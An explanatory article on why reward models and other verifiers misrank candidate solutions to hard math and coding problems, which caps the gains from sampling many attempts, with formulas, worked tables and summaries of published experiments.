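# Why reward models misrank solutions to problems harder than their training data, and how this limits test-time compute

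## Background: sampling many solutions and choosing one

Test-time compute is the computation a language model uses while answering a question, rather than during training. One way to use more of it is to have the model attempt the same problem many times and return one of the attempts. In mathematics this raises scores considerably, up to a point. The attempt is usually chosen by a second model, called a *reward model*, which has learned from examples to score solutions. When a problem is harder than any in those examples, the reward model often gives a wrong solution the highest score, and further attempts then improve results little or not at all.

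### One problem, 64 attempts

One example is Problem 3 of the 2023 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's strongest school-age mathematicians. Given an integer k ≥ 2, the task is to find every infinite sequence of positive integers a₁, a₂, … for which some polynomial P of degree k, with leading coefficient 1 and non-negative integer coefficients, satisfies P(aₙ) = aₙ₊₁aₙ₊₂⋯aₙ₊ₖ for every n. The answer, which fits on one line, is all non-decreasing arithmetic progressions, including constant sequences. It is easy to check that these work, using P(x) = (x + d)(x + 2d)⋯(x + kd) for common difference d, but hard to prove that no other sequence does.

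The *solver* is the language model that writes solutions; papers also call it the generator or the policy. It picks each next word partly at random, so 64 runs on this problem give 64 different texts, which form the *candidate pool*. Experiments of this size are common. For example, *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses 64 solutions written by the model nemotron-3-super for each problem of the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest with whole-number answers, or 1,920 in all.

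A *verifier* then scores each candidate, or just accepts or rejects it. An *outcome reward model* gives one score to the whole solution. A *process reward model* scores every step, and a rule such as multiplication combines the step scores into one score for the solution. A *generative verifier* is a language model that writes out a check of the solution before giving a verdict. Unit tests for code and proof checkers for formal mathematics are also verifiers, but they run a fixed procedure and aren't trained, so no problem can be harder than their training data. One model can also be both solver and verifier, with different instructions for each role, as in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026).

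Wang and colleagues reproduce a generative verifier's findings on one attempt at this olympiad problem. The third step is the claim that the equation rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + ⋯ + r − k = 0 has, apart from r = 1, only roots of absolute value below 1. This is false for k = 2, where the left side factors as (r − 1)(r + 2) and −2 is a root. In fact, every root other than 1 has absolute value above 1, whatever the value of k. The attempt relies on the false claim to show that the differences between neighbouring terms eventually become constant, and the rest of the case depends on that, so the verifier rated the error fatal. The error is easy to miss because the step sounds like a routine remark and the differences really are constant in every valid sequence. Anyone who checked only the final answer would have no reason to look at the step.

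The *selector* consists of the verifier and the rule that turns its scores into one returned answer. The most common rule is *best-of-N*: sample N candidates and return the one with the highest score. *Majority vote*, also called self-consistency, uses no verifier and returns the most common final answer. Suppose 9 of the 64 candidates give the correct answer, the non-decreasing arithmetic progressions, while 20 conclude that only constant sequences work and the other 35 are spread over various wrong answers. Majority vote returns the mistake of the 20. Best-of-64 returns a right answer if one of the 9 has the highest score, but a single wrong candidate with an inflated score is enough to prevent that, even if the verifier ranks the other 63 perfectly.

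*Coverage*, or pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of N candidates is correct. If a solver gets a given problem right with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With 64 attempts, coverage is 47% for a solver that succeeds on 1% of attempts and 96% for one that succeeds on 5%. Coverage rises quickly even when nearly every attempt fails, which is a large part of why people use repeated sampling on hard problems.

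Coverage measures whether the pool contains a correct solution, but the user receives only the solution the selector returns. The system can therefore fail on a problem either because the solver generated no correct solution or because the selector chose a wrong one over a correct one. In the first case, more samples or a better solver can help. In the second, more samples may make selection worse, because they also add wrong solutions that happen to score well.

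### From grade-school problems to step labels

Eric Nichols and colleagues sampled many outputs and ranked them for collaborative storytelling in 2020, before the approach was used in mathematics. The standard method for mathematics comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021), which introduced a problem set and a verifier. The problem set, GSM8K, has 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them, but the language models of 2021 often failed.

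Cobbe et al. (2021) fine-tuned a solver from the GPT-3 family on 7,500 grade-school math problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and marked a solution correct if it reached the right final number. Then they trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those marks. At test time, the solver wrote 100 candidates and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter solver with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, a gain equivalent to about a thirtyfold increase in model size.

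Several details of that paper anticipate later problems. The solver was trained for only two passes over its data, because more passes made its solutions too similar and sharply reduced coverage at 100 attempts. The marks were imperfect, since some solutions reach the right number through bad reasoning. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to 400 and then started to fall, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to the risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier. They also noticed that a small verifier did surprisingly well with a large solver. They suspected that it was relying on fairly coarse cues, which work well on grade-school arithmetic, instead of checking the solutions thoroughly.

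One response was to give feedback on each step of a solution. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared this with feedback on final results, again on grade-school problems, and found the two about equally accurate. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the base model, far more human feedback and harder problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Human labellers marked steps in model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and for nearly all of the data they stopped at the first mistake. The resulting data set, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

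The process reward model trained on these labels predicts whether each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of its step probabilities. It selected a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority vote. The process reward model's lead over both widened as the number of candidates per problem grew, in tests with up to 1,860. The two reward models had different training data, which makes them harder to compare, but when Lightman and colleagues trained smaller models on identical solutions, the ones trained on step labels still did clearly better.

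So a verifier can remain useful even when it chooses from a very large pool of solutions. However, Lightman and colleagues' verifier was tested on problems from the same collection as its training problems, with solutions generated by the same solver that had produced its training examples.

### The ladder of difficulty

Most of the evidence about verifiers comes from a handful of public problem sets, which form a rough ladder.

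| Rung | Problems | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems, two to eight arithmetic steps | The final number matches |
| MATH, levels 1 to 5 | US high-school competition problems, level 5 the hardest | The final answer matches |
| OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH | Problems from national and international olympiads and similar contests | Mostly, the final answer matches |
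| IMO-AnswerBench | Olympiad problems in a form that has a short answer | The final answer matches |
| Full proofs | Problems that ask for an argument, as the IMO does | Every step holds |

These benchmarks overlap in difficulty. Some Omni-MATH problems are easier than the hardest MATH level 5 problems, and AIME problems, which appear in many experiments, are about as hard as the hardest problems in MATH and the easiest in the olympiad sets. OlympiadBench also includes physics problems.

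Which problems lie beyond the training distribution depends on the verifier. For a reward model trained on GSM8K solutions, MATH level 5 is out of distribution. For one trained on PRM800K, level 5 is in distribution but the olympiad sets are not. *Question shift* occurs when the verifier receives harder problems than it was trained on. *Step shift* occurs when the steps come from a different solver, with its own notation, length and typical mistakes, even if the problem is familiar. For example, a single GPT-4-based solver wrote the solutions in PRM800K, so a long trace from a 2026 reasoning model could be out of distribution for a reward model trained only on those solutions, even on a level 2 problem. The two shifts tend to occur together because people usually attempt harder problems with newer solvers.

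Lightman and colleagues also tested their reward models on science and mathematics exams too recent for the base model to have seen. On 84 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, with 100 candidates each, the process reward model chose a correct answer 53.2% of the time, compared with 49.1% for the outcome reward model and 32.8% for majority vote. This rules out mere memory of old test questions as the explanation. But earlier rounds of the same competitions are among the sources of the MATH dataset, so the problems were new but not much harder, and Lightman and colleagues described the shift as modest. The result therefore gives little reason to expect the same ranking ability on much harder problems.

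The hardest problems are also graded by a different standard. A reward model trained on whether final answers are correct has learned to predict whether an answer will match the reference. A proof problem may have no answer to match, and a grader has to catch errors in the reasoning, such as the false claim about roots in the olympiad attempt above.

### Where AI systems stand

AI systems can now solve International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. In 2024 a Google system solved four of the six problems over two to three days, which earned a silver-medal score. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points, which is gold level (Chen 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), scored full marks, as did seven of the 666 human contestants (GMA, *AI catches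 up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*). Companies got the problems after the human contestants had finished, and worked to a time limit. Xiaohongshu's solutions went to the IMO's organisers for grading. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the same six problems to four other AI systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and all four scored 42.

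AI systems can therefore sometimes tell good olympiad solutions from bad ones, but a perfect score on six problems does not show that the selection problem is solved. That score is no evidence of whether a reward model trained on MATH can find the one sound proof among 64 attempts by a small open model, and many published experiments use a setup like this. Experiments can measure how far beyond its training data a particular verifier remains reliable, with a particular solver and at a particular date.

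Frontier models still solve more tasks when they get several attempts, though the clearest figures come from outside mathematics. Terminal-Bench 4 is a set of 66 tasks in which a model works in a real computer terminal, writing and debugging code, configuring software and recovering from errors. Buvanesh and colleagues used accuracies from its leaderboard to compare pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, with pass@5, the rate at which at least one of five attempts succeeds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gained 13.0 points and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gained 20.9. The two models are almost level on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page, with resolution rates of 58.2% and 57.9%, so models with similar scores can apparently gain quite different amounts from retrying. Newer models have since overtaken both, and Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%.

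The 13.0 and 20.9 points are the most a perfect selector could add by choosing among five attempts, and real selectors recover only part of that. In the pools of mathematics, code and puzzle solutions that Buvanesh and colleagues studied, the selection gap (coverage minus the accuracy of the returned answers) widened as the number of candidates grew.

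## How verifier errors cap the gain from more samples

Coverage can be much higher than the accuracy a user gets. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues released logs of repeated sampling. On 128 problems from MATH, the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right in 27% of its attempts, and its coverage reached 98% with 10,000 attempts per problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that the accuracy of majority vote over the same solutions stayed near 43%. A verifier can do better than a vote, but its advantage depends on how often it makes mistakes. Iyengar gives an exact formula for this relationship for the simplest kind of selector.

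### The precision ceiling

On a given problem, a solver is correct with probability p on each attempt. The verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability t, the *true accept rate*, and a wrong candidate with probability f, the *false accept rate*. The selector returns one of the accepted candidates at random. If the verifier accepts none, the selector returns nothing, which counts as a failure.

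The chance that a given candidate is correct and the verifier accepts it is a = tp. The chance that the verifier accepts it at all, correct or not, is s = a + f(1 − p). The selector succeeds if two things happen. The verifier has to accept at least one of the N candidates, which has probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. The candidate the selector then picks has to be correct, which has probability a/s, however many candidates the verifier accepted. So

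success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

More samples affect only the factor on the right, which approaches 1, so success rises towards a/s, the *precision ceiling*. With a perfect verifier (t = 1 and f = 0), a and s both equal p, so the ceiling is 100% and the formula reduces to the one for coverage.

Suppose the verifier is fairly good, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The table compares an easy problem, which the solver gets right 30% of the time, with a hard one, which it gets right 1% of the time.

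| Candidates | Coverage, p = 0.30 | Success, p = 0.30 | Coverage, p = 0.01 | Success, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% | 10% | 5.7% |
| 40 | over 99% | 79% | 33% | 8.2% |
| 500 | over 99% | 79% | 99% | 8.3% |

On the hard problem, a pool of 500 candidates almost certainly contains a correct solution, but the selector returns one only 8% of the time. About 5 candidates are correct and 495 are wrong. The verifier accepts 4 or 5 of the correct ones and about 50 of the wrong ones, and the selector cannot distinguish between them. The first 40 candidates provide nearly all of the benefit, even though coverage at that point is only 33%.

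Accuracy reaches its ceiling after few samples because the verifier soon accepts a wrong solution. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a selector that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts a solution needs 1/s attempts on average. In the hard case that is about 9 attempts, compared with 100 for a perfect verifier. The paper's result also implies that the ceiling exceeds the accuracy of a single random attempt by an amount proportional to t − f, so a verifier that accepts wrong solutions as often as correct ones does not improve accuracy, even if it accepts 95% of both.

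### Rare correct answers and a worse verifier

The fall from 79% to 8% happened without any change in the verifier. Writing the ceiling as odds, meaning the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, makes the reason clear:

odds at the ceiling = p/(1 − p) × t/f.

The solver determines p/(1 − p), and the verifier determines t/f. When p drops from 0.30 to 0.01, p/(1 − p) shrinks about 42-fold. The verifier may also be less accurate on harder problems. If t falls to 0.7 and f rises to 0.3, t/f shrinks from 9 to 2.3, about fourfold. That change alone would lower the ceiling from 79% to 50% on the easy problem and from 8% to about 2% on the hard one.

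A verifier can therefore select poorly on hard problems even if it judges them as accurately as easy ones. Correct answers are scarcer on hard problems, so at the same error rate, the wrong answers it accepts can outnumber the correct ones, just as a fairly accurate medical test for a rare disease gives mostly false alarms. Testing whether the verifier has also become less accurate requires estimating t and f at each level of difficulty, or measuring how well it ranks solutions to the same problem.

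When correct answers are scarce, avoiding false accepts matters far more than avoiding false rejections. At p = 0.01, raising t from 0.9 to 1 lifts the ceiling only from 8.3% to 9.2%, while halving f to 0.05 lifts it to 15%. Reaching a 50% ceiling with t at 0.9 requires an f of about 0.009, which means rejecting about 99 of every 100 wrong solutions.

The formula is exact if attempts at a given problem are independent, even if the verifier's mistakes aren't random. If a reward model always accepts a particular fallacy, f includes the share of wrong solutions that contain it. But the formula applies to one problem at a time, and using a benchmark's average solve rate gives results that are too optimistic. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct had solved every MATH problem 27% of the time, its coverage after ten attempts would have been 96%. Iyengar calculated 61% from the solve rates of the individual problems.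 The figure is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

### Unit tests and the limits of resampling

Much of the early evidence for the ceiling comes from programming. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks with a few unit tests per task. They treated these tests as the verifier and used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions to which other researchers had added many more tests, as the truth. A false accept was a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list, and a program that also converted decimals to integers passed because the original tests contained only integers.

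One study sampled at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, from models including GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 family. Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that were wrong was larger for weaker models. For several of these models, programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's unfiltered first attempts, so drawing more samples could not raise their accuracy to that of a single GPT-4o attempt.

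Stroebl and colleagues also found that if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts is five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if sampling is free. Models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. At that ratio of harm to benefit, returning an accepted answer is worthwhile only if it is more than 80% likely to be correct. Even the easy problem in the table above falls just short, with a ceiling of 79%.

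Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval+ data, which covers models that are now old, and found that the false accept rate rises with the strength of the solver, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding of Stroebl and colleagues because the two measures have different denominators. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. A stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but a larger share of them pass. If the tests accept every correct program, a solver that is right 90% of the time with a false accept rate of 31% has an accuracy ceiling of 97%, and one that is right 10% of the time with a false accept rate of 1.5% has a ceiling of 88%.

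The false accept rate therefore depends on both the solver and the verifier, and it has to be measured again when either changes. The solver's effect is easier to correct for with reward models than with unit tests. Iyengar compared wrong answers from the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. With the same acceptance threshold for both solvers, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each solver, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did. The reward models had been giving the larger model's solutions higher scores, whether correct or wrong.

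### Flipping a verifier's verdicts

Unit tests can show that a ceiling exists, but experimenters don't control how often the tests are wrong. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) added errors at known rates to a perfect verifier. OLMo-2 1B, a small base model, wrote 32 solutions to each of 512 GSM8K questions. The verifier compared each final answer with the reference answer, then reversed its verdict with a fixed probability. All the selectors used the same solutions, so only the verdicts differed.

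| Way of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 0.209 |
| Best-of-32, no verdicts flipped | 0.772 |
| Best-of-32, 10% flipped | 0.531 |
| Best-of-32, 30% flipped | 0.287 |
| Best-of-32, 50% flipped | 0.211 |
| Best-of-32, checking only the answer's format | 0.213 |
| Majority vote | 0.455 |

Because the verdicts are only "right" or "wrong", many candidates tie for the top score, so best-of-32 is close to picking an accepted candidate at random. Flipping 10% of the verdicts gives t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, as in the worked example. These flips removed 43% of what selection could have gained over a single attempt. With 30% flipped, the verifier is still right more than twice as often as it is wrong, but selecting with it works much worse than a majority vote.

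If every question had the same 20.9% solve rate, the formula would give ceilings of about 70% for 10% flips and 38% for 30% flips. Hou measured 53% and 29%, lower values as one would expect when questions vary in difficulty. The ceiling rises steeply at low solve rates and then flattens out, so hard questions pull the average ceiling down more than easy questions raise it.

The verifier that checked only the format was as useless as a coin toss. Nearly all of the solver's responses have the right format, whether or not the answer is correct, so t and f are both close to 1. This kind of error is more realistic than a random flip, and it is harder to remove. Random flips would mostly cancel out over several runs of the verifier, but a verifier that measures the wrong thing repeats the same mistakes each time.

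Hou also trained OLMo-2 using these verifiers to provide the reward, and their errors did much less damage there. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement that an exact verifier produced, whereas selection kept 57%. Random errors largely cancel in training because it averages over thousands of verdicts, while the result of selection on each question depends on the verdict for a single candidate. A reward model that has worked well in training may therefore still be a poor selector.

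### The limit on majority vote

Majority vote uses no verifier, but its accuracy is still limited. As the number of samples grows, the share giving each answer approaches the solver's probability of producing that answer, so the solver's most common answer wins. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) used this to prove that accuracy converges to the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct. On all other problems, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong.

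In the olympiad pool described earlier, 9 of 64 candidates had the correct answer and 20 shared the same wrong one. If those proportions are the solver's true probabilities, a single attempt is right 14% of the time. A vote over several thousand attempts would almost never be right, although coverage would be practically 100%. A verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 would have a ceiling of 60% on the same problem, because it can pick an answer that most attempts disagree with.

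Bay and Yearick measured the limit on MATH-500, using 256 published solutions per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Coverage reached 0.88. Majority-vote accuracy levelled off at 0.45 after about 64 attempts, up from roughly 0.27 with one. The model answered correctly in more than half of its attempts on only 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's successes came from problems the model usually got wrong. The vote succeeded on these because the wrong answers were scattered over many values.

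The gap is smaller on easier problems. In the logs from Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 77% of its GSM8K attempts right, majority vote got 87% of the problems right, and coverage was 100%. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 93%, 97% and 100%.

Whether to vote or use a verifier thus depends on which kind of mistake is more common. Voting fails when the solver's wrong answers agree with one another, and a verifier fails when there are many wrong answers and it accepts too many of them. Both conditions are more likely on hard problems, and proofs often have no short answer to vote on.

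### When only the highest score counts

With most reward models, best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest score rather than using correct-or-incorrect verdicts. Iyengar shows that the ceiling then depends on the very top of the score range. The winning score tends to rise with the number of candidates, so the result eventually depends on the share of correct solutions among candidates with extremely high scores, not on the verifier's accuracy on ordinary candidates.

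Let g(y) be the density of scores at y for correct solutions and h(y) the density for wrong ones. Among candidates with score y, the share that is correct is

p·g(y) / (p·g(y) + (1 − p)·h(y)).

If this share approaches a limit at the top of the score range, the success of best-of-N approaches the same limit as N grows.

A small difference in the scores can decide whether that limit is good or terrible. For example, suppose p = 0.01 and the verifier's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 2 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones. Among candidates that score 3, 36% are correct. This rises to 80% at a score of 4 and 97% at 5, so best-of-N nearly always succeeds with a large enough pool. If the standard deviation for wrong solutions is 1.5 instead, the share of correct solutions peaks at about 7%, at a score of about 3.6, and falls towards zero at higher scores,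 so best-of-N eventually gets worse as the pool grows.

These two verifiers perform similarly in an ordinary test. Given one correct and one wrong solution, the verifier with the narrow spread ranks the correct one higher 92% of the time, and the verifier with the wide spread does so 87% of the time. A few wrong solutions with extremely high scores cause the damage, and a test on random pairs rarely includes them.

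When a selector picks at random among accepted candidates, more samples never lower the chance of success on a given problem, though they eventually stop raising it. More samples can lower that chance if the selector picks the highest-scoring candidate instead, as in the decline Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 candidates.

In practice, either kind can give higher accuracy. Iyengar tested both on solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using scores from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, returning the solution with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy with 4 to 64 candidates, while choosing among solutions that language-model judges accepted gave about 81%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, returning the solution with the highest Weaver score gave about 43%, while using a single judge's verdict on each candidate gave 46% to 49%.

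### Rules that distrust extreme scores

If extreme scores are the problem, a selector could trust them less. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out what such caution can achieve. They describe the reward model by ε, its typical error on the solver's ordinary output (the root of the mean squared error). They describe the solver by a number C that says how far its output is from ideal. For answers that are simply right or wrong, C is 1/p. If rewards run from 0 to 1, then best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at most about

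C·log(1/ε)/N + ε·√N,

leaving out constant factors. The part with N in the denominator shrinks because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good solution. The part with √N grows because a larger pool is also more likely to contain a solution with a badly inflated score.

An upper bound on the shortfall doesn't prove that the shortfall grows with N, so Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which it grows in proportion to ε·√N, up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem is about the worst case. It shows that a reward model with a small average error can ruin best-of-N at large N, but not that every such model will.

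Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, works as follows:

1. Sample N candidates and score them.
2. Choose a cutoff. Candidates below it get a weight of zero, and the others get a weight of (score − cutoff)/β, where β sets the degree of caution. The right cutoff is the one that makes the weights average 1.
3. Go through the candidates and return each with a probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first one returned.

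A candidate with an extremely high score gets more weight than the others, but it isn't automatically selected. For any fixed β, the guarantee does not get worse as N grows. With the best β, the shortfall is at most about ε·√C, and Huang and colleagues prove that no rule can have a better guarantee in general.

That guarantee has two weaknesses on hard problems. First, the best β depends on C and ε, which are unknown in advance, so in practice β has to be tuned on problems with known answers. Second, at p = 0.01, C is 100, so the guarantee only limits the shortfall to about 10ε. If the reward model's typical error is 0.1, that limit is about 1, which is the largest shortfall possible, so the guarantee is worthless. A cautious method prevents a decline at large N, but it can't compensate for a verifier that is too inaccurate when correct solutions are rare.

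The experiments are consistent with this. With Phi-3-Mini as the solver, 8,192 candidates and a weak reward model called OASST, best-of-N was 5.6% less accurate than a single attempt on GSM8K, while the cautious rule was 0.9% more accurate. With ARMO-RM, a larger reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the cautious rule 12.4%. The differences on MATH were small, and many across tasks were not statistically significant, even though Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with the cautious rule at its most favourable setting of β. They suspect that best-of-N is already close to optimal when answers are only right or wrong, and expect the cautious rule to help more in grading proofs, which they did not test.

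Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this rule is too conservative because it holds back all unusual solutions equally. They subtract a separate penalty from each solution's score. To set the penalty, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the solver's ordinary GSM8K solutions. When the network predicts a solution's features badly, the penalty is large, because the solution is probably unlike anything in the network's training data.

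With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the solver and OASST as the verifier, the penalty raised GSM8K accuracy at 512 candidates from 71.5% to 81.1%. Without it, accuracy peaked at 79.3% with fewer candidates and then declined. Yu and colleagues also tried two harder datasets without retraining the network.

| Accuracy with 512 candidates | Reward score only | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
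| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On both harder sets, the selector did best when it ignored the reward model and returned the most familiar-looking solution. This is strong evidence that the reward model's scores made selection worse there. However, the MATH-500 figures are suspiciously low, given that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family, solved about 27% of these problems in a single attempt in Bay and Yearick's data. The penalty may partly be favouring answers in the format the grader expects, as it does in Yu and colleagues' examples.

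A simpler precaution is to stop sampling at the right point. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show that under certain conditions, as N grows, the quality of the returned answer either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best N, which their method, HedgeTune, finds using a set of responses that have both verifier scores and true scores. A single turning point is safe to assume if correctness changes direction at most once as the verifier's score rises, but a more erratic verifier could produce several peaks. They tested HedgeTune on general instructions to a chat model, using a larger reward model's scores as the truth, so its value for mathematics is still unknown.

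### Choosing the budget from a small pilot

All of these rules take the solver and the verifier as given. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, uses the success formula to decide how to spend a fixed budget on them. It starts with a pilot, typically 8 to 64 solutions to each of a set of problems with known answers, along with the verifier's verdicts. It uses the pilot to estimate how p, t and f vary across problems, then predicts the success of each option and picks the best. The options include which solvers to use, how many samples to draw, how often to consult the verifier and how strict to make the acceptance threshold.

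Iyengar fitted the planner on half of the problems in each benchmark and tested it on the other half. Its choices came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best option in hindsight. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points on at least one benchmark. For instance, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because the smallest budgets were too small for even one of its samples.

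An example from software repair shows why the best use of a verifier depends on the number of attempts. A 32-billion-parameter agent tried to fix bugs from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and a language model served as the verifier by scoring its patches. With one attempt per issue, the agent fixed 32.5%. Adding the verifier with a threshold of 0.5 cut this to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. The planner used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

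The planner also made better choices when it modelled how the verifier's accuracy varied with issue difficulty. Its choices were then 0.33 points below the best option, compared with 2.36 points when it used one average t for all issues and false accept rates that didn't depend on difficulty. Its predictions of best-of-N accuracy were less precise. On the same software issues, they were off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 for simply extending a fitted curve.

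The planner cannot raise the precision ceiling, and the quality of its choices depends on the pilot. When Iyengar used the oldest systems as a pilot to forecast the coverage of much newer ones, the predictions from small pilots were far too low. The same would presumably happen if someone calibrated on MATH and then moved to olympiad problems, which none of the study's benchmarks cover.

Running the pilot on the hard problems themselves also has drawbacks. If the solver succeeds in 1% of attempts, sampling 32 solutions per problem will produce a correct one for only about 27% of the problems. That leaves plenty of wrong solutions to estimate f, but very few correct ones to estimate t. For most of the problems, the pilot also wouldn't show whether the solver rarely succeeds or never does.

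## Telling a solver's failure from a selector's failure

Anyone with the stored solutions and an answer key can check, for each problem, whether a wrong answer came from the solver or the selector. The system's accuracy alone is not enough to tell.

### Sorting failures on a frozen pool

The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample N solutions to each problem, store them and add nothing afterwards.
2. Label every candidate as correct or incorrect, using a reference answer, a thorough test suite or an expert grader. Keep the labels away from the selector.
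3. Compute coverage.
4. Run the selector on the stored candidates and record which one it returns.
5. Put each problem into one of three groups: solved, no correct candidate, or correct candidate not chosen.

Selectors need to be compared on the same pool of samples, because otherwise differences in sampling luck would be mixed up with differences in selection quality. The verifier also must not influence the sampling. In step-by-step search, its scores determine which partial solutions the solver continues, so a pool may lack a correct solution because of the verifier's scores, and other methods are needed to separate the solver's errors from the verifier's.

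Here is the procedure applied to ten problems with eight candidates each.

| Problem | Correct candidates | First candidate | Returned candidate | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Right | Right | Solved |
| 2 | 7 | Right | Right | Solved |
| 3 | 6 | Right | Right | Solved |
| 4 | 5 | Wrong | Right | Solved |
| 5 | 3 | Right | Wrong | Correct candidate not chosen |
| 6 | 2 | Wrong | Right | Solved |
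| 7 | 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct candidate not chosen |
| 8 | 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct candidate not chosen |
| 9 | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | No correct candidate |
| 10 | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | No correct candidate |

The solver failed on two problems and the selector on three. Coverage is 80% and the returned answers are 50% accurate. The 30-point difference is the *selection gap*. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) calls the same difference the generation-verification gap. The paper used 33 reward models and language-model judges to score solutions by Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 points, and because they all scored the same solutions, these differences come from the verifiers alone.

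The *oracle gap* instead compares coverage with the accuracy of a simple reference choice, usually the first candidate. The first candidate is right on four of the ten problems, so the oracle gap is 40 points, which is the most any selector could add to the accuracy of a single attempt on this pool. The selector in the example added 10 points.

A verifier can also raise accuracy without doing much selecting. If it is stronger than the solver, it can work out the answer itself and then look for a candidate that matches. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of video question answering, separates the two abilities by fixing the pool of candidates, accepting only answers from that pool, and measuring how much each verifier gains from seeing the candidates. Of five verifiers, the weakest gained the most. A verifier's lead over majority vote is therefore weak evidence that it can judge other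 models' reasoning.

### Counting what a selector fixes and spoils

A selector can lose answers that were already right, as on problem 5. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, keeps these losses separate from the gains. A problem is *recoverable* if the reference candidate is wrong but another candidate is correct. A signal is *available* if the verifier produces something usable for that problem, such as a test that runs or a verdict in a readable format. Where there is no signal, the selector falls back on a default, usually the first candidate. Then

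gain = R × q − C × h.

R is the share of problems that are recoverable and have a signal, and q is the share of those on which the selector picks a correct candidate. C is the share of problems that have a signal and a correct reference candidate, and h, the harm rate, is the share of those on which the selector returns a wrong candidate. In the ten-problem example, where every problem has a signal, the gain is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, which is the rise from 40% to 50%.

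Harm matters most when the solver is already good. If the first candidate is right on 90% of problems and another 5% are recoverable, a harm rate of 5% lowers accuracy by 4.5 points, so even a selector that fixed every recoverable problem would have a net gain of only half a point.

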